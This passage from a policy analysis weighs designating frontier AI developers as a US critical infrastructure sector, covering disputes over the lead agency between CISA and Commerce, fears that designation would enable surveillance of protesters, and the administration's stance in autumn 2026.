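Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that at least frontier models would one day count as critical infrastructure, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as IT. Kolasky made a similar prediction about OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators.

These predictions are compatible with the developers already belonging to the IT Sector. Both men seem to have meant an explicit government decision that AI companies are critical, which sector membership does not provide. Hayden's prediction could also come true without the creation of an AI sector.

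Hayden expected agencies to fight over which of them would lead the sector. He compared AI with the attempt to create a space sector, which he said was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every agency has to agree on the choice. CyberScoop noted that the Commerce and Treasury departments had played larger roles in AI policy under Trump.

Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the group's report with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice. It already manages eight sectors and coordinates infrastructure policy across the government. This matters because banks, utilities and agencies may all rely on the same model.

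CISA's staff cuts and its absence from the White House's AI task force suggest that its weakness is a shortage of people and influence. By September 2026, it had about 250 new employees waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026).

Commerce also has a plausible claim to lead an AI sector. It houses NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on AI security, and it led the information and communications sector under Clinton's 1998 directive. But in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's best models. A developer might hesitate to describe its security weaknesses to a department that could use them as grounds for another restriction.

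If Commerce led the AI sector and CISA continued to lead the IT sector, a company like Anthropic would have two lead agencies. During an attack, its security team might have to brief both.

Whether AI formally gets its own sector may matter less than either side thinks. In March 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the government should be guided by relationships rather than stick rigidly to the designated lead agencies, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. The advice is sensible in an emergency, when a bank will call whichever official it trusts. It also weakens the case for a new sector, since a developer with good contacts at one agency would gain little from a formal assignment to another.

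Kolasky doubted that officials could simply add a sector and tell it to function like the others, because the existing 16 "are all over the place". He also pointed out that every sector would still need to understand its own dependence on AI. An AI council could tell its members how to protect their models, but it wouldn't know which water utilities could operate without those models.

### Fears of surveillance

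Some critics oppose designation because it might harm the industry's opponents. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, November 2026), an article in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, argued that designation would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about US citizens. The magazine's sources said the main result would be more surveillance of people who criticize AI.

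In an earlier article, Boguslaw described monitoring that Anthropic already does. Its security team used alerts from an outside company to steer an executive around a protest. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime as threats to track. Boguslaw feared that designation would give developers more government intelligence and more influence over what agencies treat as a threat. He also feared that officials might then label ordinary opponents as extremists.

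Anthropic did this monitoring without a separate AI sector, so refusing to create one would not stop the monitoring. The group's proposals concern foreign governments and other attackers, but don't mention protesters. The 2015 information-sharing act wouldn't help much either, because it covers technical threats to computer systems, not information such as the names of people planning a march.

The fear that a separate AI sector would be used to monitor protesters has some basis. Lead agencies are supposed to help share information about physical threats as well as cyberattacks, and a company could describe a protest outside its data center as a physical threat. CISA already has this role for the IT Sector, so a new sector would add no new power. But it could make this kind of information sharing more common, because its council would consist largely of the companies activists were protesting.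 A president who created the sector could reduce the risk by barring agencies from using it to collect information about lawful protest.

### The administration's position in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the administration was more interested in using AI to protect infrastructure than in classifying AI as infrastructure. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported on September 29 that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted to bring AI into critical infrastructure to improve its security. Cairncross also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there.

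CISA's leadership had shown no enthusiasm for a new sector, and one would not suit Andersen's focus on particular systems. Neither of the agency's main plans for working with AI companies, ANCHOR-CI and an information-sharing center, required one.

A decision on whether to add an AI sector would most likely come during the review of NSM-22. If Trump replaces the memorandum, he will have to say which sectors he is keeping and could add AI. He could also reduce the number of sectors or give them a smaller role, which would fit Andersen's approach better.
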